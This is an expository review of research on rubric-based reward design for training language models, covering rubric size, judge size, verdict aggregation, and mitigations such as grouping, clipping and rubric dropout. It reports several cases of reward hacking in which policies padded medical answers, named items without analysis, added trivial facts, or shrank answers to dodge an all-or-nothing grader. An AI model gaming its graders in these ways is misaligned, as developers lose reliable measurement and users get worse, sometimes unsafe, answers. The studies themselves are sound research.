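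Mei and colleagues conclude that results on research tasks improve steadily as rubrics grow, while short rubrics work better for reasoning tasks. The table doesn't show steady improvement on research tasks, though the conclusion is plausible because a research answer has to cover many points and a long rubric rewards each of them. The policy trained with 15 to 25 criteria had the lowest score on three of the six benchmarks, and on ResearchQA it scored 7.7 points lower than before rubric training.

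It is hard to see why 20 criteria would harm a policy when 6 or 27 don't. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, and the researchers report only one result for each rubric size. If a score can drop by 8 points for reasons unrelated to rubric size, the longest rubrics' 1.7-point lead over the shortest on ResearchQA is weak evidence that longer rubrics work better.

The case for short rubrics on reasoning tasks is somewhat stronger, since they did best on all three benchmarks, beating the longest rubrics by an average of 3.8 points. Each test had 400 questions, so that lead is about twice the error we would expect from the choice of questions alone. Training also adds variation. When Mei and colleagues trained two policies on the same rubrics from different starting points, one scored 3.0 points higher on GPQA and the other 2.5 points higher on MMLU-Pro.

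The table also shows how many criteria the rubric writer was asked for, which may differ from how many it wrote. The scores for 5 to 8 criteria are identical to those of a policy elsewhere in the study whose rubrics averaged 10.5.

In another comparison from the study, rubric size seemed to matter less than it does in the table. GPT-5's rubrics averaged 24.4 criteria of about 5 words each, while rubrics from existing datasets averaged 8.9 criteria of about 27 words. Policies trained on the two sets scored within a point of each other on five of the six benchmarks. However, some of GPT-5's short entries are levels on a five-step scale, so its rubrics may not cover three times as much.

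Mei and colleagues also warn that criteria can become too specific. They had the policy write new rubrics after each round of training. Between the first and second rounds, the share of rubrics with numerical thresholds rose from 3.8% to 41.7%, and the MMLU-Pro score fell from 77.5 to 74.3, which they blame on overly specific criteria. But in the third round the share was still 40.2% and the score rose to 78.0, so numerical thresholds alone can't explain the fall.

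### Making criteria harder to meet

A rubric can have many criteria and still be too easy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, argue that loose criteria limit how much a policy can improve in training. Once all of a policy's answers meet a criterion such as "explains the diagnosis", GRPO can no longer use it to distinguish better answers from worse ones. To raise this limit, they built a dataset of about 110,000 questions whose rubrics become more demanding in three steps.

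They first have a language model draft criteria from the question, a sample answer and a set of principles, such as "each criterion should check only one thing". The sample answer keeps the criteria close to what answers contain. A model given only the question tends to write generic criteria, or criteria for things that no answer would include.

Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write drafts in this way, because each model has its own blind spots. A model then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.

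In the last step, a model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for qualities that make an answer exceptional and that the merged rubric doesn't already cover. For a programming question, "Is the code correct?" might lead to a criterion about handling an unusual input without slowing down. Zhang and colleagues refined their rubrics in a similar way, as described earlier.

To measure what each step adds, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical questions with four versions of the rubrics.

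| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| Written by GPT-5.1 in one go | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With sample answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With drafts from several models merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every step helped on both tests, but the simplest rubrics produced most of the gain. On HealthBench they added 38.1 points, and the three refinements together added 5.3. Part of the 38.1-point gain probably came from teaching a base model to answer questions properly.

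Only the last step tests the claim about a ceiling. It added 1.2 points on HealthBench and 3.9 on LLMEval-Med, which modestly supports the claim. The step keeps all the old criteria, so the rubrics become longer as well as harder, and either change could have helped. RubricHub's medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria, although its principles recommend 3 to 25.

The paper also points out that even a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters averages only about 0.6 out of 1 on its rubrics. That average shows that a policy has room to raise its score, but not that a higher score means a better answer. A criterion can be hard to meet because it requires a detail that few readers would want.

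Keeping easy criteria makes sense, even when every answer meets them. The criterion "Tells the patient to call an ambulance" provides no training signal while all 16 answers in a group include that advice, but if one answer leaves it out, that answer loses reward. If the criterion were removed, the policy could drop the advice and lose no reward.

### A few dense criteria or many small ones?

Criteria can also become more specific without becoming more numerous. In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question. A separate judge with only 1.7 billion parameters, which stayed fixed throughout training, used the rubrics to score the answers.

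To train the rubric writer, they paired an answer from the current policy with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and treated the newer one as better. This is right only as long as training is improving the answers. A rubric earned more reward the further it moved the judge's scores for the two answers apart:

$$\text{reward} = 0.7 \times (\text{newer answer's score} - \text{older answer's score}) + 0.3 \times \text{format}$$

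The format term is 1 if the judge can read the rubric and 0 otherwise.

Across 100 test questions, the average criterion grew from 59 to 112 characters during training, while the average rubric stayed at three or four criteria. One question asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, its rubric had five equally weighted criteria, such as "Correctly calculates the maximum area". After training it had three, and 80% of the weight was on one that gives the answer, 144, which a small judge can look for even if it can't follow the proof.

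With a different set of instructions, the rubric writer came to do the opposite, writing shorter criteria and averaging 11.4 per rubric. Li and colleagues also compared instructions that asked for 5 to 10 criteria with their main instructions, which produced fewer, denser criteria. The resulting policies averaged 67.6 and 69.5, respectively, across twelve benchmarks.

This is weak evidence for dense criteria, because the main instructions also allowed "dealbreaker" criteria and more flexible scoring, and a single programming test accounts for 1.4 of the 1.9 points. Dense criteria tend to be compound, and judges often credit a compound criterion after finding only one of its parts.

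### Do small judges need narrower criteria?

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write that smaller judges may need more precise rubrics, while larger judges can tolerate coarser ones. They cite only the EvoLM study for this link with judge size. They also list the effects of granularity among the field's established findings.

That study varied the size of the judge but not the precision of the criteria. Li and colleagues repeated the whole training process with six Qwen judges. The middle column shows how often each judge, using the rubrics developed with it, picked the better answer on RewardBench 2.

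| Judge's parameters | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| 4 billion | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.5 | 67.1 |
| 14 billion | 67.6 | 69.0 |
| 32 billion | 66.5 | 67.7 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best policy although it was much less accurate than the larger judges. Li and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that large judges work even with vague criteria, so the rubric writer has less incentive to be precise. They did not test this or report how precise the rubrics became with each judge. The survey restates their suggestion as a claim about what judges need.

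The differences between the policies' scores may need little explanation. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with judge size, and most of the differences come from two programming tests. Without those tests, the averages range only from 66.7 to 67.9, and the policy trained with the largest judge scores slightly higher than the others.

Another experiment in the EvoLM study comes closer to testing whether small judges need specific criteria more than large ones do. Li and colleagues gave judges either the trained rubrics or less specific ones written by an untrained Qwen model. The trained rubrics raised RewardBench 2 accuracy by 19.8 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge and by 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family. The smaller judge should have gained more if small judges needed specific criteria more. Of two 7-billion-parameter judges from other families,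 one gained 3.4 points and the other lost 1.4, so a judge's family may matter more than its size. The trained rubrics also had fewer criteria and less even weights, so specificity may not be the only cause of these changes.

Specific criteria don't fully make up for a weak judge either. RubricHub trained the same policy on its detailed medical rubrics with four different judges. The policy scored 60.3 on HealthBench with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 62.3 with a 30-billion one, and about 66 with the 120-billion and 235-billion ones. Gunjal and colleagues also found uneven results across judges, but they compared using rubrics with using none, so their results don't test the survey's claim. Testing it would require training with coarse and fine versions of the same rubrics, each with judges of several sizes.

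### When precise measurement draws effort away

Another EvoLM prompt calls for a three-paragraph summary of how AI affects software development that uses certain words and avoids others. The trained rubric puts 80% of the weight on layout and word rules and 20% on content. Li and colleagues explain that a small judge can check the rules more reliably than the content.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of them well, a bonus for those tasks draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid a bonus for test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When tasks compete for the same time, a flat salary can work better than a bonus.

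An invented example applies this to a rubric. An answer has room for ten sentences, of which $x$ state facts and $y$ help the reader apply them. Both are useful, but each extra sentence of one kind adds less than the one before:

$$\text{quality} = 10\sqrt{x} + 10\sqrt{y} \quad \text{with} \quad x + y = 10$$

The judge's score reflects only part of this quality. If it includes a share $p$ of the value of the facts and a share $q$ of the value of the advice, the reward is $10p\sqrt{x} + 10q\sqrt{y}$, which is highest when $x/y = (p/q)^2$.

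| Value of facts registered | Value of advice registered | Sentences of facts and advice | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 and 5 | 44.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 8 and 2 | 42.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 and 0 | 31.6 |

In the second row, the developer has written precise criteria for the facts, and the judge now measures them perfectly. Facts therefore earn their full value in reward, while advice earns only half of its value. Changing the answer from five sentences of each to eight of facts and two of advice raises the reward from 33.5 to 35.4 but lowers its quality.

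If the developer knows that the judge misses half the value of the advice, doubling the weight on advice restores the even split. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a strong bonus for a badly measured task is expensive because employers must pay workers extra to accept pay that depends on luck. A policy needs no such compensation, but a heavier weight on unreliable verdicts makes its training noisier.

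The argument seems to fit the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained, whose answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise. The EvoLM study's results also fit. Its policy scored 86.2 on the programming test HumanEval+, compared with 73.7 for a policy trained on rubrics from an untrained Qwen model. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, the EvoLM policy scored lower, 42.2 compared with 45.9. With only one run of each, this pattern could be due to chance.

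A RubricHub experiment doesn't fit so well. Its judge was poor at checking criteria about faults, so the team left them out, and the HealthBench score rose from 63.2 to 66.2. HealthBench itself deducts points for faults, so dropping those criteria should have lowered the score. The noise from the unreliable criteria apparently did more harm than the lack of an incentive to avoid faults.

The argument doesn't apply when the tasks don't compete. If the answer can get longer, the policy can add facts without cutting advice, although a longer answer takes more of the reader's time. Tasks can also support each other. When Mang and colleagues rewarded sound reasoning in mathematics, correct final answers became more common too.

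Holmström and Milgrom also assume that workers do some useful work without a bonus, which a bonus for other work could displace. A base model that rarely gives useful advice can't lose much of it when the reward favours facts. For a more capable starting model, a KL penalty can protect good behaviour that the rubric doesn't reward. But this protection is often weak. EvoLM and Mei and colleagues both set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001, and RubricHub removed the penalty.

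### Students who write to the criteria

Education researchers have described a similar problem in people. Harry Torrance, in *Assessment as learning?* (2007), examined colleges and workplace training in England, where students had detailed criteria and coaching on how to meet them. He accepted that this helped more of them succeed, but argued that it also encouraged them to aim only at the criteria, so that "criteria compliance" came to replace learning.

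In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), Royce Sadler observed that an experienced teacher may find one essay excellent although it scores only moderately on the listed criteria, and another mediocre although it does well on each of them. He argued that adding criteria can't fully solve this, because criteria overlap, the important qualities vary from one essay to the next, and a judgement of the whole can depend on how its parts work together. He preferred that teachers judge the whole work and then explain their judgement with whichever criteria matter for it.

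Both accounts concern people who know the criteria and can decide how to respond to them. A policy usually doesn't see its rubric during training and learns only from the scores. Hiding the criteria from students might make it harder for them to tailor their work to the rubric, but a policy can learn what the rubric rewards from the scores on thousands of its answers.

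## Should verdicts be yes-or-no or graded, and how should they be combined?

After writing a rubric, a developer still has to choose whether the judge answers each criterion with a yes or no, a grade or a probability, and which rule, called the *aggregation*, combines those verdicts into one reward. Most developers use the weighted sum from the first section. Either choice can change what a policy learns, even if the wording of the criteria stays the same.

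### Forms a verdict can take

When a judge answers "Yes" or "No" to a criterion, it gives each word a probability. The difference between their logarithms shows how firmly it leans towards yes:

$$D = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A developer can use this *raw score* directly or turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function. To keep only the yes or no, the developer records 1 if $D$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The developer can also ask for a grade, such as 0 to 3 for how fully the answer meets the criterion.

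In *RLBFF*, another NVIDIA study, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue against grades because people use scales differently, as described earlier, and because "very concise" is harder to tell from "concise" than "concise" is from "not concise". They had a language model turn graders' written comments into criteria with verdicts, such as "code readability: no". They dropped the 13.8% of verdicts that were "partially", since a comment rarely shows whether that means 10% or 90%. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the yes or no, but used $D$, which is continuous, as the reward.

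This model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, compared with 78.5 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. Most of the gain seems to come from the specific criteria rather than the yes-or-no format, because the score was 79.9 when the yes-or-no labels recorded only whether an answer was helpful. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on graded labels for the same criteria, so their argument against grades is untested.

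### When one confident verdict outweighs two others

Judges are more decisive about some criteria than others, which affects any reward that averages raw scores. In this invented example, answer A meets the second and third criteria, and answer B meets only the first.

| | Raw scores on the three criteria | Average raw score | Average of yes-or-no verdicts | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
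| Answer A | −4, 5, 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Answer B | 20, −4, −4 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

B has the higher average raw score, although it meets fewer criteria, because the judge's confidence that it meets the first criterion is extremely high. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain*, $\Delta_k$, as the difference between a judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion and its average score for answers that don't. Here the gains are 24, 9 and 9, so equal weights don't give the criteria equal influence.

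For two answers $i$ and $j$ and $K$ criteria, they split the difference in reward into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar{\Delta}\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \text{noise}$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of criteria that answer $i$ meets, $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if it meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gain, 14 in the example. With equal gains, A would lead by 14/3, or 4.67. The imbalance in the gains subtracts 6.67, which leaves A 2 points behind.

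Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion so that its gain was 1, using the correct verdicts to calculate the gains, but this made the rankings of raw scores worse. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. An error of 2 points is 8% of a gain of 24 but 22% of a gain of 9. Some of the imbalance in raw scores is useful, because it gives less influence to criteria on which the judge can hardly tell success from failure.

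Their own method, dual-center clipping, limits extreme scores instead. It pools all the scores for a group of answers and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that keeps scores as close as possible to their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the low median to that median, and lowers any score above the high median to that one. In the example, the medians are −4 and 5, so B's 20 becomes 5. B's average falls to −1, and A wins.

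The table shows how often each method ranked a whole group of answers correctly, with two judges. PointRubric is a public dataset with a correct verdict for every criterion. For RubricHub-6, Fan and colleagues took RubricHub prompts with 16 criteria, generated six answers to each, and had a model supply the correct verdicts.

| What the reward averages | Mistral 7B, PointRubric | Mistral 7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6 27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6 27B, RubricHub-6 |
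|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Probabilities | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Raw scores | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Raw scores with equal gains | 70.3% | 12.4% | 79.1% | 22.0% |
| Clipped scores | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Yes-or-no verdicts do badly partly because this measure counts a tie as an error. In training, a tie does less harm than a reversed order, because it only fails to favor the better answer, while a reversed order favors the worse one. Another measure is whether the top-scoring answer was one of the best, with partial credit for ties. On that measure, Qwen's yes-or-no verdicts on PointRubric reached 95.0%, close to the 96.2% for raw scores. With the weaker Mistral judge, yes-or-no verdicts reached only 68.1%, compared with 87.1% for raw scores.

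Clipping helped clearly in some settings and hardly at all in others. On a separate test set, where hard criteria counted three times as much in the correct ranking, clipping beat raw scores with Mistral (80.2% to 75.8%) but did slightly worse with Qwen (81.0% to 81.6%). Capping only the high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, and adding the lower limit raised that only to 1,007.

In training, the differences were larger. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral 7B on writing prompts, with Qwen as the judge and three runs per method. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, which scores answers from 10 to 100. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, on probabilities to 48.5, and on clipped scores to 52.2. Probabilities ranked answers no better than raw scores but trained a better policy, so limiting extreme scores may help training in ways the ranking test doesn't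 measure. Fan and colleagues didn't train a model on yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest alternative.

The study also defines the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. By that definition, an answer that omits a vital warning but adds two trivial details is better than one that includes only the warning, so these results can't show whether adding up verdicts is the right way to combine them.

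### Do coarse verdicts leave less to exploit?

With a continuous reward, a policy can gain from every small change that raises the reward, such as a phrase that increases the judge's confidence from 80% to 90%. A yes-or-no verdict changes only when the judge's confidence crosses a threshold, which could make it harder to game.

A milder version of this idea keeps the reward continuous but gives it a ceiling. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares the reward model's score $r$ for an answer with its scores for $M$ reference answers to the same prompt:

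$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref},m})$$

The reward is the average probability, according to the reward model, that the answer beats a reference. An answer that scores 4 points above every reference earns 0.98, and doubling that lead adds less than 0.02. The policy therefore gains little from extreme scores, which are often the least reliable. GRPO can undo some of this protection by magnifying small differences between answers whose rewards are near the maximum.

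In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested an all-or-nothing reward for factual accuracy. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on this reward, on a 0-to-10 rating of overall quality, and on VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the web pages support.

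| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with VeriScore as the reward reduced false claims, but the policy became much worse at open-ended questions. When a reward measures the share of claims that are supported, a policy can raise it by adding trivial true claims. An answer with nine supported claims and one false one scores 0.9, and adding ten trivial truths raises that to 0.95. Chen and colleagues found that policies exploited VeriScore by adding irrelevant facts and resorting to general statements. The all-or-nothing reward is 0 if an answer contains any false claim, so adding true claims can't make up for an error.

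Having two levels doesn't explain the difference on its own. Answer quality still fell when the researchers turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a pass mark of 0.5, which lets ten true claims offset ten false ones. But coarseness may also have helped, since the policy exploited the same verifier's bias toward certain styles of answer when it rated factuality from 0 to 10.

The all-or-nothing reward could also be gamed, because an answer that says very little contains no errors. With a weak KL penalty, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

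The reward can also produce many ties between answers. Suppose an answer makes 30 claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. Only 4% of answers are free of errors, and in half of all groups of 16 answers, every answer gets 0. If the policy cuts its answers to 13 claims, 25% are free of errors, and fewer than 1% of groups have only zeros. The policy therefore gets more reward and more useful feedback from shorter answers, even if the claims it dropped were mostly true.

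### How easy criteria pay for a vital one

Dilution can happen in any rubric that adds up its verdicts. Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The vital one is telling the user to call an ambulance. An answer that meets this criterion and seven others gets a reward of 0.8. A worse answer that leaves out the ambulance but meets the same seven criteria and the remaining two, a reminder to drink water and a definition of "angina", gets 0.9.

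One remedy is to group criteria that must all hold:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{total weight of the groups in which every criterion holds}}{\text{total weight}}$$

If the ambulance criterion is grouped with four others that the answer already meets, and the remaining five stay separate, the first answer still gets 0.8. An answer that leaves out the ambulance but adds the two easy extras loses the whole group, worth 0.5, and gains only 0.2, for a reward of 0.5.

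This works only if the answer usually meets the other criteria in the group. If each of the other four holds with probability $p$, independently of the others, meeting the vital one adds an average of $0.5\,p^4$. At $p = 0.9$ that is 0.33, but at $p = 0.5$ it is only 0.03, less than the 0.1 that the criterion earns in the plain sum. Grouping strengthens the incentive only when $p$ is above about 0.67, so a weak policy may gain less reward from learning the vital step than it would under the plain sum.

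### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports what happened when a policy could make this trade. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, using the weighted sum. They then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on each question's rubric. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

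Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy gave a 10,890-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which warned against a wordy referral.

The study's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of care. It then rewrites each group as one description ending in a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group. The researchers also tested simpler changes, with three training runs for each.

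| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
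| ProRubric, four-level verdicts | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric, everything in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and the worst run with grouping beat the best run with the sum. This is good evidence that how a reward combines criteria matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arithmetic, because the judge also gave one verdict per group instead of one per criterion.

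Graded and yes-or-no verdicts did about equally well when the criteria were grouped, so requiring every criterion to hold doesn't seem essential. When all the criteria were in one group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers in training tied, which may explain the lower coverage. Failure clauses added 2.3 points of appropriateness, which is small enough to be variation between runs.

Reweighting the criteria did not help either, even though it tripled the weight of critical ones and gave no weight to duplicates and formatting. In the chest-pain example, if the ambulance criterion had triple weight, an answer that left out the ambulance would lose 3 of 12 points, more than two easy extras could make up. With 20 or 30 criteria, a policy has many more extras with which to make up the loss.

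### Length, judges and data

Length may explain only part of the low appropriateness score of the policy trained on the sum, which wrote about four times as much as the untrained model. Halving the length limit cut its answers by 42% but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. This is the weaker evidence, because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's average. The stronger evidence is that the policy trained on one overall score scored almost 10 points higher, even though its answers averaged 10,700 characters.

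A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, to 49.3, but coverage then rose only to 28.4, so the penalty mainly kept the policy from learning.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both graded the answers and wrote ProRubric's groups, which could favour the method. But the result was similar when another model wrote the groups, with 38.1 for appropriateness against 39.8 in the matching run. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different company, scored the untrained model at 33.7, the sum at 14.4, the unchanged criteria in groups at 22.4 and ProRubric at 20.3. These scores confirm that the sum does damage and that grouping helps, but they give no reason to prefer the full method to plain grouping.

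When the judges saw no rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided. They disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to it in only 33% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%.

To check the data, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on answers from RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. The rubrics were therefore good enough for choosing between finished answers, but problems began when a policy could search for new ways to raise its score. This kind of fine-tuning also reduced performance elsewhere, including a 12-point drop on GPQA-Diamond for a larger model.

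### Why one overall score can beat the sum

The simplest remedy, a single score for the whole checklist, did about as well as ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues had also tried it. Because no item has a fixed weight, the judge can give a low score to an answer that doesn't mention the ambulance, even if it meets nine criteria out of ten.

Before any training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the edits changed each reward. The table gives the average change on a 100-point scale.

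| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Leave out the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

No criterion penalizes the needless test, so it barely changes the sum. The overall score falls by 4.5 points, probably because a judge reading the whole answer marks it down for including the test. Summing also gives a lot of credit for merely naming things, and the other methods give much less.

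None of the rewards falls much when the key advice is left out. Grouping was supposed to penalize that omission heavily, but the untrained model probably fails most groups already, so its reward can't fall much further, as in the calculation with $p = 0.5$. Before training, grouping helps mainly because it stops rewarding easy additions.

An overall score depends more on the judge's preferences. For example, a policy exploited the 0-to-10 factuality ratings through style, although that verifier had only the answer and some web pages to work from, without a detailed checklist like the medical judge's. An overall score also doesn't show developers which criterion an answer failed.

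### Where no collapse appeared

The researchers also trained policies on science, dialogue and writing prompts. For these comparisons they measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids unnecessary material.

| Subject | Untrained model | Change with the weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
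| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Training on the sum improved writing, and judges without a rubric preferred the trained writing model almost every time. They also preferred the trained model in dialogue, though less strongly. In science the judges disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model in 1% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferring it in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to give more weight to the completeness of the trained model's longer answers than to their padding.

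A weighted sum therefore doesn't always cause a collapse. The medical rubrics were unusually easy to exploit by naming things. Naming an item raised the score 32% as much as adding real substance did, compared with 13% in dialogue and no detectable effect in the other two subjects. The paper leaves open why writing improved. The difference in credit for naming doesn't explain it, because the writing rubrics rewarded unrequested substance almost as much as the medical ones did.

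Users sometimes want a long list. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 62.9 with the sum and 61.1 with ProRubric. Its answers with ProRubric sometimes left out minor topics.

In science, grouping the criteria unchanged or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Both the wording of the groups and the way the reward combined them apparently mattered there.

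### Is the sum or the rubric to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal to rubrics that omit important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes its reversal to summing the verdicts, because appropriateness changed even though the criteria stayed the same. But its appendix also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. There, the researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

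| Appropriateness | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

One criterion raised the result under the summed reward by 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the unchanged criteria did. It had a similar effect under the other two rewards, so the two explanations seem to describe separate faults that each account for part of the loss.

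The added criterion had some advantages, since it asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' test and carried as much weight as an average group (a fifth of the total in a rubric with four groups). It worked mostly by discouraging long answers, and the training judge applied it badly. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed the criterion, 52% of the failures were unwarranted.

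ProRubric also changes more than the aggregation, because a failure clause can forbid something the original checklist never mentioned. Grouping criteria can't correct poor priorities. In one rubric, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the group about recognising an emergency had a quarter of the weight, while the group about possible causes had half, because its weight came from more criteria. The emergency group also failed if the answer left out advice not to eat or drink, so that omission lowered the score as much as failing to recommend urgent care.

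Every trained policy in the last table scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, which reached 54.1 with cautious answers that covered less. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so a policy can make up for failing one group by doing well on another. After training with ProRubric, the policy's medical answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before.

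## What keeps a rubric from being exploited during training?

Grouping criteria or using a stronger judge reduces gaming, but the medical policies still wrote padded answers with either change. Stopping training early also limits the damage if the developer can tell when the answers start to get worse. Developers can also vary or rewrite the criteria during training, fix them beforehand, penalise known tricks or use several judges at once.

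### Changing which criteria count

A criterion is easier to exploit if it earns credit in the same way at every step. Many training rubrics include generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can collect that credit on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout*, a study from Scale AI, makes such habits pay less reliably by ignoring a random part of each rubric at each training step:

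$$r = \frac{m_1 w_1 c_1 + \dots + m_k w_k c_k}{m_1 w_1 + \dots + m_k w_k}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if the step keeps criterion $j$ and 0 if it drops it. At least three criteria always remain.

All the answers to a prompt are graded on the same selection of criteria, called a *mask*, which changes at the next step. Without a shared mask, the rewards would not be comparable. For example, the judge might grade the short ibuprofen answer from the first section on the pharmacist, the alternative and the explanation, and the long one on the blood-pressure warning, the kidneys and the pharmacist. The short answer would then score 5 out of 6 and the long one 11 out of 11, and the long answer would win only because its test was easier. A shared mask also makes the total weight of the kept criteria the same for every answer, so that weight cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

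A shared mask can still favour the wrong answer at a given step, for example by leaving out the criterion about the first two sentences, but these errors tend to average out over many steps. Dropout changes how steady an answer's lead is. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 3 points on average, but the first lead vanishes half the time and the second only one time in 64. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a much noisier reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

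They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench-Hard and 368 questions from ResearchQA, none of which were in the training data.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, the reference score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

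| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
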